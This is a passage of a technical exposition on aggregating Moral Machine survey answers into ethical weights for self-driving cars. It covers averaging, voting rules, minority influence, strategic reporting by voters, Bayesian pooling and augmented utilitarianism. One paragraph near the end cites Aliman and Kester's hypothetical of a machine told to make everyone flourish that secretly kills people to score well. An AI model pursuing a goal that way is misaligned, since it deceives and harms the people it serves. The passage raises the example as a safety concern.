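where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives 84 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 98 percent. Apart from its scale, the curve has almost the same shape as the Bradley-Terry one, so little depends on the choice between them.

Fourteen answers are not many for estimating 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters and 10 attributes, the learned weights led to the same group decision as the true ones in 84.3 percent of tests after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4 percent after 100. With 20 attributes, the figure for 30 comparisons fell to 74.6 percent. They acknowledge that the Moral Machine data may include too few answers per person to model individuals accurately,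 but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when they combine the individual models.

### From 30 million numbers to 23

After the second step, the system has 23 weights for each of 1.3 million people, or about 30 million numbers. The third step takes the mean of each weight across all the people, which leaves 23 numbers.

Ideally, the summary would reproduce the whole spread of rankings in the population. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to calculate the weights that come closest to doing this. Instead, they looked for the single set of weights whose scores come closest to the average of everyone's scores, and proved that it is the mean of everyone's weights.

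The proof is correct, but an average of scores, like an AMCE, does not show how much people differ. If 60 percent of a population put a weight of +2 on sparing the young and 40 percent put −2, the average is the same as if everyone put +0.4.

The 40 percent still influence the result by reducing the weight on age from 2 to 0.4, so other attributes, such as the number of people, will outweigh it more often. But when two groups differ only in age, the car always spares the young.

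Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights to save time. A car has a fraction of a second to decide, and they thought consulting millions of models in that time was impossible and that even a random sample would take too long. The claim about sampling is doubtful for a choice between two outcomes. Scoring one option with 10,000 sampled models takes 230,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in about a millisecond, and a sample of that size estimates the vote to within about one percentage point.

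A better argument for averaging is that individual errors cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues quote Vincent Conitzer and others, who suggest that a combined moral view may be better than any individual's for this reason. This works if people's answers scatter at random around a shared view. But averaging treats a minority's considered view like an error, since both depart from the mean.

### A vote by a single model

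The fourth step applies a voting rule to the rankings that the averaged weights predict. Voting rules often choose different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for these rankings, every monotonic and neutral rule selects the option with the highest average score, either as the sole winner or tied for first place. A rule is monotonic if moving an option up in some rankings never harms it, and neutral if it treats all options alike, whatever their names. Nearly all common rules have both properties, including the Borda count and plurality, which chooses the option with the most first places.

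The proof depends on a relation called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, A swap-dominates B whenever A has the higher average score.

Now suppose that A swap-dominates B, but a monotonic and neutral rule accepts B and not A. Wherever a ranking with A above B is more common than the same ranking with A and B exchanged, we convert the surplus into the exchanged version. This only moves B up and A down, so by monotonicity B still wins and A still loses. But the conversion has also made A and B trade places throughout the votes, so by neutrality A must now win. This is a contradiction, so if the rule accepts B, it must also accept A.

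Real populations may not have this structure. In the earlier example, 60 percent of voters ranked three options X, Y, Z and 40 percent ranked them Y, Z, X. Plurality chooses X and the Borda count chooses Y. Neither X nor Y swap-dominates the other, because more voters hold the ranking X, Y, Z than Y, X, Z (60 percent against none), but more hold Y, Z, X than X, Z, Y (40 percent against none). No single set of weights in the Thurstone-Mosteller model could produce these votes. The voting rules agree in the fourth step because one model generates all the votes, as if one slightly inconsistent person had cast them.

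*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the theorem to two less demanding kinds of dominance. One requires only that at least as many voters prefer A to B as prefer B to A. When votes are unrestricted, several well-known rules can choose an option that loses to another in this sense. When the votes come from a suitably regular model, many rules choose the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues think this helps designers, who can justify a decision by citing the attractive properties of all these rules. That justification is weaker than it looks, because the rules have those properties with respect to the predicted votes, which may not resemble the votes people would cast.

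The averaged model has one practical benefit, which Noothigattu and colleagues call stability. In the earlier Borda count example, the presence of Z reversed the order of X and Y. When the votes come from a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, removing losing options never changes the winner.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on the Moral Machine data by generating 3,000 dilemmas. For each one, they compared the option picked using the averaged weights with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent of cases with ten.

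These figures are high, but they do not measure how the system treats minorities. With two options, the Borda winner is the option that gets more than half of the sampled votes. A system that followed the majority in every dilemma would therefore score 100 percent, and any dilemma in which averaging let a minority prevail would count as an error.

Both sides of the comparison also use the same fitted models, so the test cannot show whether the models describe people correctly. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check this, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted.

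They also tested averaging on simulated voters, where it matched the benchmark in up to 93.9 percent of dilemmas with five options. Each simulated voter's weights varied at random around one common set. No separate group held a different moral view, so the test could not show how averaging affects such a group.

### How often a minority wins

Feffer and colleagues studied the case the simulation left out. Their population has a majority and a minority, and the members of each group agree completely with one another. They treat each group's weights as a vector, an arrow whose direction represents the group's priorities. With two attributes, the arrow can be drawn on paper, with one weight measured to the right and the other upwards. Every vector has a length of 1, so the two groups' vectors can differ only in direction.

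The difference between two options is also an arrow, obtained by subtracting the attributes of one from those of the other. A group prefers the first option if this arrow lies within 90 degrees of its own vector. Two groups therefore disagree when the arrow is within 90 degrees of one vector but not of the other. The directions for which this happens form two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the groups. Feffer and colleagues assume that the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, which gives

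share of choices on which the groups agree = (180° − angle between the groups) / 180°

The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, closer to the majority's. Whenever it disagrees with the majority, it must agree with the minority. So the minority's share of the disputed cases is a ratio of two angles:

minority's share of disputes = angle between average and majority / angle between the groups

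For a 30 percent minority, the average is 0.7 times the majority's vector plus 0.3 times the minority's. The results depend on how far apart the groups are:

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Angle between average and majority | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

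At 90 degrees, the majority might care only about the number of people and the minority only about the number of children. The average weights are then 0.7 for people and 0.3 for children. In a dispute, one option has more people and the other has more children. The minority wins if the difference in children is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the difference in people. This happens in 26 percent of disputes.

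At 150 degrees, the groups' weights point in mostly opposite directions, so they largely cancel out. The resulting average is closer to the majority's view because more people hold it. The minority therefore loses the largest share of disputes when disputes are most common. Smaller minorities do even worse relative to their size. A 10 percent minority wins 7 percent of disputes at 90 degrees and about 2 percent at 150 degrees.

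### Why length matters

Feffer and colleagues give every vector the same length, but Noothigattu and colleagues describe no such adjustment. They average the weights as the fitting procedure produces them, so longer vectors have more influence on the average.

The length of a group's vector has a large effect on how many disputes the group wins. If a 30 percent minority's vector is at 90 degrees to the majority's and equally long, the minority wins 26 percent of disputes. If its vector is twice as long, the average weights are 0.7 and 0.6, and it wins 45 percent. If its vector is half as long, it wins 13 percent. To win exactly 30 percent, it would need a vector about 19 percent longer than the majority's.

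As in the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent answers produce larger weights, and so a longer vector. Someone who chooses the option with one more child in 98 percent of comparisons counts twice as much in the average as someone who does so in 84 percent. People who follow a simple rule, such as always sparing the larger group, may answer more consistently than people who consider many attributes at once. But a person who hesitates because a dilemma is hard does not necessarily care less about it.

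With only 14 answers per person, the length of a person's vector is even less meaningful. Some set of 23 weights can usually reproduce all 14 answers exactly. When that happens, the best-fitting weights grow without limit, as they did for the respondent who always spared the children. Noothigattu and colleagues mention no ceiling on the weights. Without one, the vector's length depends on when the software stops searching as much as on the person.

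Giving every vector the same length would remove these accidents. But it would also give someone who answered at random as much influence as someone with a clear view, and put the minority back in the position that Feffer and colleagues describe.

### Reporting strategically

So far everyone has reported their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens if the groups choose their reports to get the best result for themselves. They can report weights in any direction, but the length of the weight vector stays at 1.

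By misreporting its weights, the majority can always make the average point in the same direction as its own true vector. Suppose again that 70 percent of people care only about the number of people, and 30 percent care only about children. The minority contributes 0.3 to the average weight on children. To cancel this, the majority pretends to count being a child against a person, and reports weights of 0.90 for people and −0.43 for children. Multiplied by the majority's 70 percent share, these contribute 0.63 and −0.30 to the average. The average weights are then 0.63 for people and zero for children. The minority now wins no disputes, compared with 26 percent when everyone was honest.

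This works whatever the minority reports, because the majority contributes an arrow of length 0.7 and the minority one of length 0.3. The longer arrow can cancel anything the shorter one adds sideways and still have some length left in the majority's direction.

The minority has less influence over the average. Whatever the majority reports, a 30 percent minority can turn the average by at most 25.4 degrees, the angle whose sine is 0.3/0.7. It does this by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting average. Against an honest majority, this strategy would win the minority 42 percent of disputes when the two groups' true weights are 60 degrees apart, 28 percent at 90 degrees and 17 percent at 150. At 60 degrees the minority has to exaggerate its disagreement with the majority, but at 150 degrees it does better by understating it.

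A Nash equilibrium is a pair of reports from which neither group can gain by changing its own. The majority can always bring the average back to its true vector, so it would change any report that led to a different average. In every equilibrium, therefore, the average equals the majority's true vector, and the majority wins every dispute. The example above is an equilibrium because the majority has what it wants and the minority's honest report already moves the average as far in the minority's favor as any report could.

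An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180 degrees minus the minority's greatest pull, which for a 30 percent minority is about 155 degrees. If the groups are 160 degrees apart, the majority has to report a view that leans 25 degrees away from the minority's report to keep the average on its own vector. But the minority's true view is almost directly opposite the majority's, so the minority can bring the average closer to its own view by turning it in either direction. It switches its report to the side the majority is leaning towards, which leaves the average 149 degrees from the minority's true vector instead of 160. The majority then leans the other way, the minority switches back, and the reports never settle. For a 45 percent minority, this instability begins at about 125 degrees.

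Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group could report strategically without conspiring, as long as each person knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. That is a lot to know, and one person among 1.3 million has almost no effect on the result. The Moral Machine's users also had little reason to answer strategically, since their answers did not control any cars. Strategic reporting is a more realistic danger when a few dozen people know that their answers will determine real decisions.

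The danger is greater if lengths are free as well. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examine systems that learn from the ratings of several people with different values. In one example with two attributes, the first person values only the first attribute and the second person values only the second, each with a weight of 1. Option A has 1/2 of each attribute, and option B has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. When both people are honest, the total scores are 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins. If the first person falsely reports a weight of −1 on the second attribute, the total for A falls to 0.5 and B wins. Under their true weights, the first person's score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second person's falls from 0.5 to zero.

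Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, for example by exaggerating the weight of an attribute that nobody really cares about.

### Medians and lotteries

One defence is to take the median of each weight separately, which statisticians call the coordinate-wise median. Exaggeration then has little effect, because raising a weight that is already above the median doesn't change the median. Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that no individual can gain from lying under this rule, although a group acting together sometimes can. The rule is also stable in their model. But more than half of the model's population holds the majority's weight on every attribute, so the medians always equal the majority's weights and the minority has no influence on the result.

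With more than two groups, taking the median of each weight can discard everyone's view. If three groups of equal size each give a different attribute a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0, the median weight for every attribute is 0, and the car has no basis for choosing. Averaging would give each attribute a weight of one third.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a more cautious version of the median that allows for uncertainty in the estimated weights. It gives people only a small incentive to lie, and the incentive shrinks as each person answers more questions. This guarantee holds only if the system can adjust each attribute of its decisions independently. Crash dilemmas do not meet this condition, because sparing more children may mean sparing fewer people.

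They also show that, without such extra assumptions, a method that never rewards lying can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, where k is the number of people. This is a worst-case limit and a poor guide to typical cases, but it rules out a general solution.

Randomized dictatorship draws one person at random and follows that person's weights, which gives the minority influence in proportion to its size. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if that person is drawn, and then an honest report gives that person the best result.

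Feffer and colleagues collect several objections to it from earlier work. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who studied such schemes in the 1970s, found them unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle major social decisions. Conitzer and others add that people may trust their colleagues' judgment more than a randomly chosen person's.

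How often the draw takes place also matters. If a manufacturer draws one person and installs that person's weights in every car, the minority has a 30 percent chance of winning every dispute and a 70 percent chance of winning none. With a separate draw for each crash, the minority wins a share of disputes more dependably, but two identical crashes can end differently.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) offers a way to share decisions among voters without a lottery. The method keeps a separate model for each voter and uses voting rules that take account of earlier decisions. One rule gives every voter the same budget and splits the cost of each winning option among its supporters. Groups that have often won have less left to spend, so groups that have often lost can win later.

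To test such rules, they fitted a model to the Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds, with 100 options in each. For comparison, they fitted one pooled model to 100 answers from each country. The pooled model chose the same option as a simple count of the countries' votes in 84 percent of rounds. Pooling equal numbers of answers mostly favoured the most popular option instead of blending the countries' views in proportion. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction more evenly and left the less satisfied countries better off.

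The proportional rules have limits too. Chandak and colleagues guarantee that a group that makes up 30 percent of voters and always agrees will approve of at least 30 percent of the decisions. This count includes decisions that everyone approves of, so a minority that agrees with the majority half of the time already has more than its 30 percent, even if it loses every dispute. To secure a proportional share of disputes, designers would have to apply the rule to disputed cases alone. Proportional rules would also make the outcome of a crash depend on which crashes had come before it. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule of this kind can fully prevent strategic voting.

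### How far the model's assumptions hold

The finding that a minority wins less than its proportional share depends on several simplifying assumptions. The first to question is that the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar assumption in its experiments. It fits weights for 137 countries and compares them on 10,000 random dilemmas, in which each of 24 attributes is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.

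Real crashes have no such symmetry. Suppose the differences between options follow bell curves. If options typically differ three times as much in the number of children as in the number of people, the 30 percent minority at 90 degrees wins 58 percent of disputes. If they differ three times as much in the number of people as in the number of children, it wins 9 percent. The minority's share therefore depends on the mix of dilemmas, just as an AMCE does.

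Feffer and colleagues say that they made the groups uniform only to simplify the analysis, and that the problem would not disappear if members of a group differed. Such differences can make the problem smaller or larger, because the members' vectors partly cancel, which shortens the group's average vector. If the majority's views are spread evenly up to 60 degrees either side of its average and the minority is united, the minority wins about 30 percent of disputes with the majority's average view, which is its proportional share. If the minority is the divided group instead, it wins about 22 percent. Averaging therefore favours united groups, and a minority whose members share only part of an outlook loses more than the basic model predicts.

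Counting disputes also treats them all as equally important, but under averaging a minority tends to win the disputes in which its score difference is large. If each dispute counts in proportion to that difference, a 30 percent minority wins 46 percent of what it has at stake at 60 degrees, 39 percent at 90 and 11 percent at 150. Randomized dictatorship would give it 30 percent in each case. At 90 degrees, the majority also does better under averaging, winning 92 percent of its stakes instead of 70. Both groups therefore have reason to prefer averaging to randomized dictatorship when their disagreement is moderate. The case against averaging is strongest when the minority's view is nearly the reverse of the majority's.

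It is hard to say which of these situations the Moral Machine's users are in. With a 30 percent minority at 90 degrees, averaging and a majority vote would differ in about 13 percent of choices, but Noothigattu and colleagues found that they differed in only 1.8 percent. This may be because their dilemmas contained few real disputes. Chandak and colleagues report that randomly generated options usually produce very similar preferences across countries, so they had to select options on which the countries disagreed.

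But the gap can be small even when some people disagree sharply with the rest. A 5 percent minority at 90 degrees would produce a difference of 1.7 percent, almost exactly what Noothigattu and colleagues found, while winning only about 3 percent of its disputes. Researchers would have to examine individual weights to find out whether such a minority exists, but 14 answers per person are too few to estimate those weights well.

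## Estimating individual and cultural weights together

Fourteen answers are too few to estimate one person's 23 weights, but answers from similar people can help. Partial pooling uses them by estimating each person's weights as a compromise between that person's answers and the average of a group. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied this method to the Moral Machine in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). (The lead author, Richard Kim, is not the Kim who wrote with Donaldson and Hooker.) They built on a theory from cognitive science that people learn abstract moral principles from those around them and so come to share many of their group's values.

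### From characters to features

Someone who spares a female doctor rather than an ordinary man may value doctors, women or both. Kim's team therefore assigned weights to abstract features that several characters share, such as being female, old or a doctor.

Each outcome starts as a list of 24 counts, which cover the 20 characters and circumstances such as crossing on a red light. A table of ones and zeros, called A, records which character has which of 18 features. If swerving would save two old men and one old woman, the count for "old" is 3. The score is then a weighted sum of the features:

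features = A × characters

score = w₁ × feature 1 + … + w₁₈ × feature 18

The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the scores for swerving and staying into a chance of swerving.

Using features leaves fewer weights to estimate, and an answer about an old man also provides information about old women. But this approach assumes that a character's value is the sum of its features, and the researchers filled in the table themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that a later model could learn the features from data, as children seem to do.

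### Individuals within a group

The model assumes that each person's list of weights comes from a bell curve around the group's average:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for person i, w_g is the group's average list, and Σ_g is a covariance matrix. Its diagonal shows how much members of the group differ on each feature, and its other entries show which weights tend to go together. For example, a group that cares a lot about babies probably cares about pregnant women too.

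The covariance matrix lets the model use one of a person's weights to estimate another. Suppose the group's average weight is 1 for both infancy and pregnancy, the two weights vary equally among members, and their correlation is 0.8. If someone's answers show a weight of 2 on infancy, the model estimates a weight of 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 on pregnancy, even if that person has never judged a dilemma with a pregnant woman. The estimate will be wrong for anyone who combines the two values in an unusual way.

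The model estimates the individuals and the group together, using Bayes' rule:

P(w, w_g, Σ_g | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | w_g, Σ_g) × P(w_g) × P(Σ_g)

The left side is the probability of a complete set of weights, given the answers. On the right, the first factor is high when the individual weights fit people's own answers, and the second is high when those weights are typical of the group. The last two factors are the assumptions made before seeing the data. Kim and colleagues centred the prior for the group's average on zero and used a standard prior for the covariance matrix that mildly favours weak correlations.

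To illustrate the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen Danish respondents. Each respondent has 18 weights, for a total of 1,782, which is more than the number of answers. The estimates are possible only under the assumption that the Danes resemble one another. The three respondents presented in detail still have visibly different weights.

### Predicting the next five answers

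To test the model, the researchers took the first 13 answers of 10,000 respondents. From these people they drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Each model learned from a person's first eight answers and then had to predict the other five. Kim and colleagues compared four models:

| Model | Weights attach to | Own weights for each person | Uses other people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | characters | no | yes |
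| Benchmark 2 | features | no | yes |
| Benchmark 3 | features | yes | no |
| Hierarchical model | features | yes | yes |

Predictions improved as the sample grew, except under benchmark 3, which estimates each person's weights from that person's choices alone. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over benchmark 2 to its individual weights, and its advantage over benchmark 3 to its use of information about the group.

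The test supports partial pooling as a way to predict people on average, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts people with unusual views. A model that predicted 80 percent of the answers from 95 percent of people, and only 40 percent from everyone else, would still score 78 percent overall. The test also provides no evidence that countries are the right groups to use, because the researchers treated each sample, drawn from the whole website, as one group.

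### Slow answers

People tend to take longer over a choice when the evidence is evenly balanced. Kim and colleagues used this to check their model against 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, leaving out any answer that took more than two minutes. For each dilemma, they calculated how far the predicted chance of swerving was from 50 percent. Respondents took longer when the predicted chance was closer to 50 percent.

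This suggests that the differences in score reflect something about how hard a choice is. Response times could also make estimation faster, since a quick answer suggests a large difference in score. But people also take longer to read a crowded scene, and the comparison doesn't separate reading time from moral difficulty.

Two options can also score nearly the same for two different reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers, where strong priorities conflict, with a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, where nothing important is at stake. A weighted sum can give a difference near zero in both cases. In the paper's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

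### What happens to a dissenter

For a single weight, partial pooling comes down to a short formula:

compromise = (own estimate / sampling variance + group mean / group variance) / (1 / sampling variance + 1 / group variance)

The sampling variance measures how much a person's own estimate would change if they answered another equally long set of questions. The group variance measures how much the members' true weights differ.

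Suppose that a respondent's answers suggest a weight of −1 on being young, meaning she would rather spare the elderly. The sampling variance of that estimate is 1, and her group has a mean of +1 and a variance of 0.25. Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives (−1 + 4) / 5 = +0.6, so the model's estimate for her now favours the young.

This is a reasonable guess if the group's weights really follow a bell curve. Only about 2 percent of members would then have a negative weight, and most people with an estimate of −1 would be ordinary members whose few answers happened to be atypical. About 9 percent of those with that estimate would be true dissenters, and the model would reverse the views of most of them.

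More answers would protect her. The sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so if it is 1 after one session of 13 dilemmas, it is 0.25 after four. The compromise is then zero, and it falls to about −0.3 after 100 answers in total and about −0.8 after 500. But Moral Machine respondents completed only about one session each on average.

The size of the minority also matters, because a large minority increases the group variance. Suppose that the members of a majority all have a weight of +1 and those of a minority all have −1, and that the model fits one bell curve to both. For a member of the minority whose own estimate is −1, with a sampling variance of 1, the results are:

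| Size of minority | Group mean | Group variance | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.2 | 0.96 | −0.39 |
| 5 percent | 0.9 | 0.19 | +0.60 |

Partial pooling hardly changes the average weight, so a system that averages everyone's weights will make much the same decisions as it would without pooling. Pooling matters more for methods that keep people's models separate. If each model's prediction counts as a vote, almost all of the 5 percent minority's votes will go to the majority's choice. If the system instead uses one person's fitted weights, drawn at random, the minority's view will no longer have a 5 percent chance of deciding the outcome. Kim and colleagues leave the problem of combining people's weights to others, and suggest the averaging method of Noothigattu and colleagues.

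### Choosing the groups

Now suppose the researchers place the same respondent in a subgroup with a mean of −0.8 and the same variance of 0.25. The compromise becomes (−1 − 3.2) / 5 = −0.84. Her answers are the same, but the estimate is now close to her view instead of reversing it.

The choice of groups is a moral choice because it determines whose opinions count as evidence about a given person's opinions. Researchers can compare how well different groupings predict people's answers, but a grouping that predicts a small minority's answers much better may barely improve the average prediction, so someone has to decide how much errors in predicting that minority's answers matter.

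Kim and colleagues suggest that a group could be a country, a culture or a region with shared customs. Countries are convenient because the website records roughly where people are. If the respondent lived in a country with a mean of +0.2 instead of +1, however, her compromise would be −0.04 instead of +0.6. Two people who gave identical answers would get weights with opposite signs because of where they live. That is hard to justify when the models are meant to represent individuals in a vote.

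It is also a poor use of the data if most disagreement lies within countries. The Moral Machine's country clusters differ mainly in how strongly they hold the same preferences, so a person's country is little help in predicting whether that person rejects them. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, although they studied consumer products rather than life-and-death decisions. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to make 11 choices each between AI systems with different ethical principles.

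The researchers compared a single set of weights for everyone, weights that varied by country and by use (medical, financial or educational), and a mixture model, which assumes that the population contains several types of people, each with its own weights, and infers the types from the answers. The mixture model with four types fitted best. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 12,148, against 12,403 for the single set and 12,660 for the weights by country and use. On a measure that penalises extra parameters less, the weights by country and use did better than the single set but still worse than the four-type model.

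Some types were more common in some countries than in others. People in China were about 16 percentage points more likely than average to belong to the largest type, and Australians about 12 points less likely. The smallest type, 8 percent of respondents, put a weight of 2.08 on avoiding harm, while no other type put more than 0.18 on it. Pooling almost completely hid what mattered most to this minority, because avoiding harm had a weight of only 0.14 in the single set of weights and ranked fifth out of 11 principles.

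The largest type, with 47 percent of respondents, needs more caution. Carroll and colleagues call it "ethically disengaged" because its weights are close to zero, but people who clicked at random would have the same weights. The lower weights for China could likewise reflect less consistent answers as well as different values.

### Types or a continuum

Mixture models can protect a dissenter, but only with enough data. Suppose that 93 percent of a population have a weight of +1.14 and 7 percent have −0.8. The mean and variance are then about 1 and 0.25, as in the earlier example. For a respondent with an estimate of −1 and a sampling variance of 1, a mixture model with these two types built in gives a 42 percent chance that she belongs to the minority. Her expected weight is about +0.3, which still has the wrong sign. If she gives four times as many answers and her estimate stays the same,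 that chance rises to almost 100 percent and her expected weight becomes −0.8, compared with zero under the single bell curve.

Detecting that a minority exists takes far fewer answers per person than identifying its members. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that one comparison per person reveals only a population's average weights, while two reveal the whole distribution. The results assume a very large population, freely chosen questions and weight vectors of equal length. Under those conditions, a designer could learn, for example, that 7 percent of people hold an opposing view and reserve some influence for it without knowing who they are.

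It remains unclear whether moral views form types. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people predict one another's choices in games about dividing money. A model with a continuous range of motives outperformed more than 15,000 models with discrete types in matching these predictions. This is evidence about how people think of others' values, which may differ from how those values are distributed. Carroll and colleagues also tried a continuous model, and it fitted worse than a single set of weights. Such a model normally includes the single set as a special case, so this result suggests a problem with the estimation and is only weak evidence about whether types are real.

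*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a mixture of eight sets of weights for deciding who receives humanitarian aid first. How much each set counts for a participant depends on information about their background. In a test on 5.6 million simulated sessions, the model recovered the hidden groups fairly well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nowak has not yet trained it on real answers, and plans to compare it with a hierarchical Bayesian model because real samples will be much smaller. Using background information brings back the problem with countries, since a dissenter whose background is typical of the majority would start with the majority's weights.

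All these models assume that people differ in their weights but use the same kind of rule. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a separate rule to each person. For example, one person may count a patient's dependents, while another considers only whether there are any. This avoids pulling anyone's estimates towards a group's, but each person has to answer enough questions for the model to infer their rule.

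### Finding the missing attributes

If the model lacks the attribute that a person cares about, no choice of groups will help. Estimating that person's weights separately gives values close to zero. Partial pooling moves them towards the group's average, so the person appears to hold the majority's view.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a way to search for missing attributes. They fitted two models to about 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between groups of pedestrians. One was a sum of weights for each character, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The other was a neural network, which can learn complicated patterns but is hard to interpret. The researchers took the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most, looked for what those dilemmas had in common, added it to the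 weighted sum and repeated the comparison.

The researchers compared the weighted sum with the network because the raw data can be misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 respondents chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11 to 26 percent chose to save the animals. The weighted sum differed most from the data on the first dilemma. The network also predicted that few people would save the animals there, so the researchers did not change the weighted sum to fit that result.

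The weighted sum's predictions differed most from the network's when a person was crossing illegally, an animal was crossing legally, and the car was heading for the person. In one such case, 30 percent of respondents let the person die. The network predicted 27 percent. The weighted sum predicted 70 percent because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in value between the person and the animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a separate attribute for saving humans over animals, and later others for age, gender and combinations of attributes. These additions raised the weighted sum's accuracy from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, the same as the network's.

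The search also suggested three new effects, which the researchers tested in preregistered experiments, with 2,086 people recruited in all:

- People spared criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percent less often than they spared other humans over dogs.
- They tended to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. Three of the four differences that the researchers had predicted were statistically significant.
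- When there was no crossing signal, they gave women and athletes the benefit of the doubt more than men and large people. All four predicted differences were significant.

These results show that a simple utility function can miss real moral distinctions even when it predicts most answers. But the network received only a description of each dilemma, with no information about who was answering. The method therefore finds attributes that change the overall share of answers each option gets, and could easily miss an attribute that matters only to a few percent of people.

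It also cannot explain why people disagree about the same dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that even always predicting the most common answer to each dilemma would match only 80.4 percent of individual answers. Predicting the rest would require information about the person as well as the crash.

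## A proposal to include emotion and culture in the utility function

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, propose a utility function that includes information about the person who judges. They call their framework augmented utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism evaluates an action by its outcome alone, while Aliman and Kester also consider who acted, what they did, whom it affected and who is judging.

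They want societies to write such functions, which they call ethical goal functions, for their machines. In transport policy, Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) describes a proposal to require the software of self-driving vehicles to follow ethical goal functions.

### Why outcomes are not enough

A classical utility function has the form U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after an action. Suppose that one car kills a pedestrian because its brakes fail, and another kills a pedestrian by swerving to protect its paintwork. If s′ records only that a pedestrian has died, both cases get the same score, although most people would judge them very differently. Aliman and Kester therefore write

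U_x(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation beforehand, a is the action, s′ is the outcome and x is the perceiver, the person making the judgement. Two perceivers can give the same event different scores.

A defender of U(s′) could include the history in the outcome, so that "a pedestrian died to save some paint" and "a pedestrian died because the brakes failed" are different states. The objection therefore applies to functions whose outcomes leave out the history. However, an outcome that includes the full history still doesn't specify who is judging it.

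In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), Aliman and Kester also worry about machines that achieve a goal in a way nobody wanted. A machine told to make everyone flourish might secretly kill people until only a few remain, all flourishing and unaware of the killings. A function that measures only the survivors' well-being would give this plan a high score. People alive today would be horrified by the plan, so a function that includes their judgement of the whole process would not score it highly.

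Aliman and Kester apply the same reasoning to a problem in population ethics. If populations are ranked by total welfare, 10 trillion people with lives barely worth living can rank above 10 billion with very good lives. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Other philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations satisfies every condition that seems reasonable. Aliman and Kester argue that such proofs do not apply when the ranking depends on the mental states of the people judging. But this solution gives up a ranking that is valid for everyone, and it relies on the reactions of people alive now, which leaves out the future people whose lives are at stake.

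### The psychology behind the formula

The title of their paper refers to the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby summarised as "only variety can destroy variety". A system that faces many kinds of disturbance needs enough different responses to deal with them. Similarly, a utility function has to distinguish the cases that people distinguish. Otherwise, an attacker could look for cases that people judge differently but the function scores alike, and use them to make the machine behave badly.

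Aliman and Kester's formula can include every perceiver, but they judge such failures by the intuitions of most people in a society. By that standard, a decision that offends only a minority is not a failure.

Their account of emotion comes from the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett. She rejects the picture of a rational layer of the brain struggling with an older emotional one. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain builds every mental state from sensations inside the body, information from the surroundings and past experience. People are aware of their bodily sensations as affect, a feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less intense. Affect contributes to every decision, including those that seem coldly rational. Aliman and Kester turn this into a calculation with two steps:

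mental state = m_x(event, bodily sensations, past experience, surroundings)

score = v_x(mental state)

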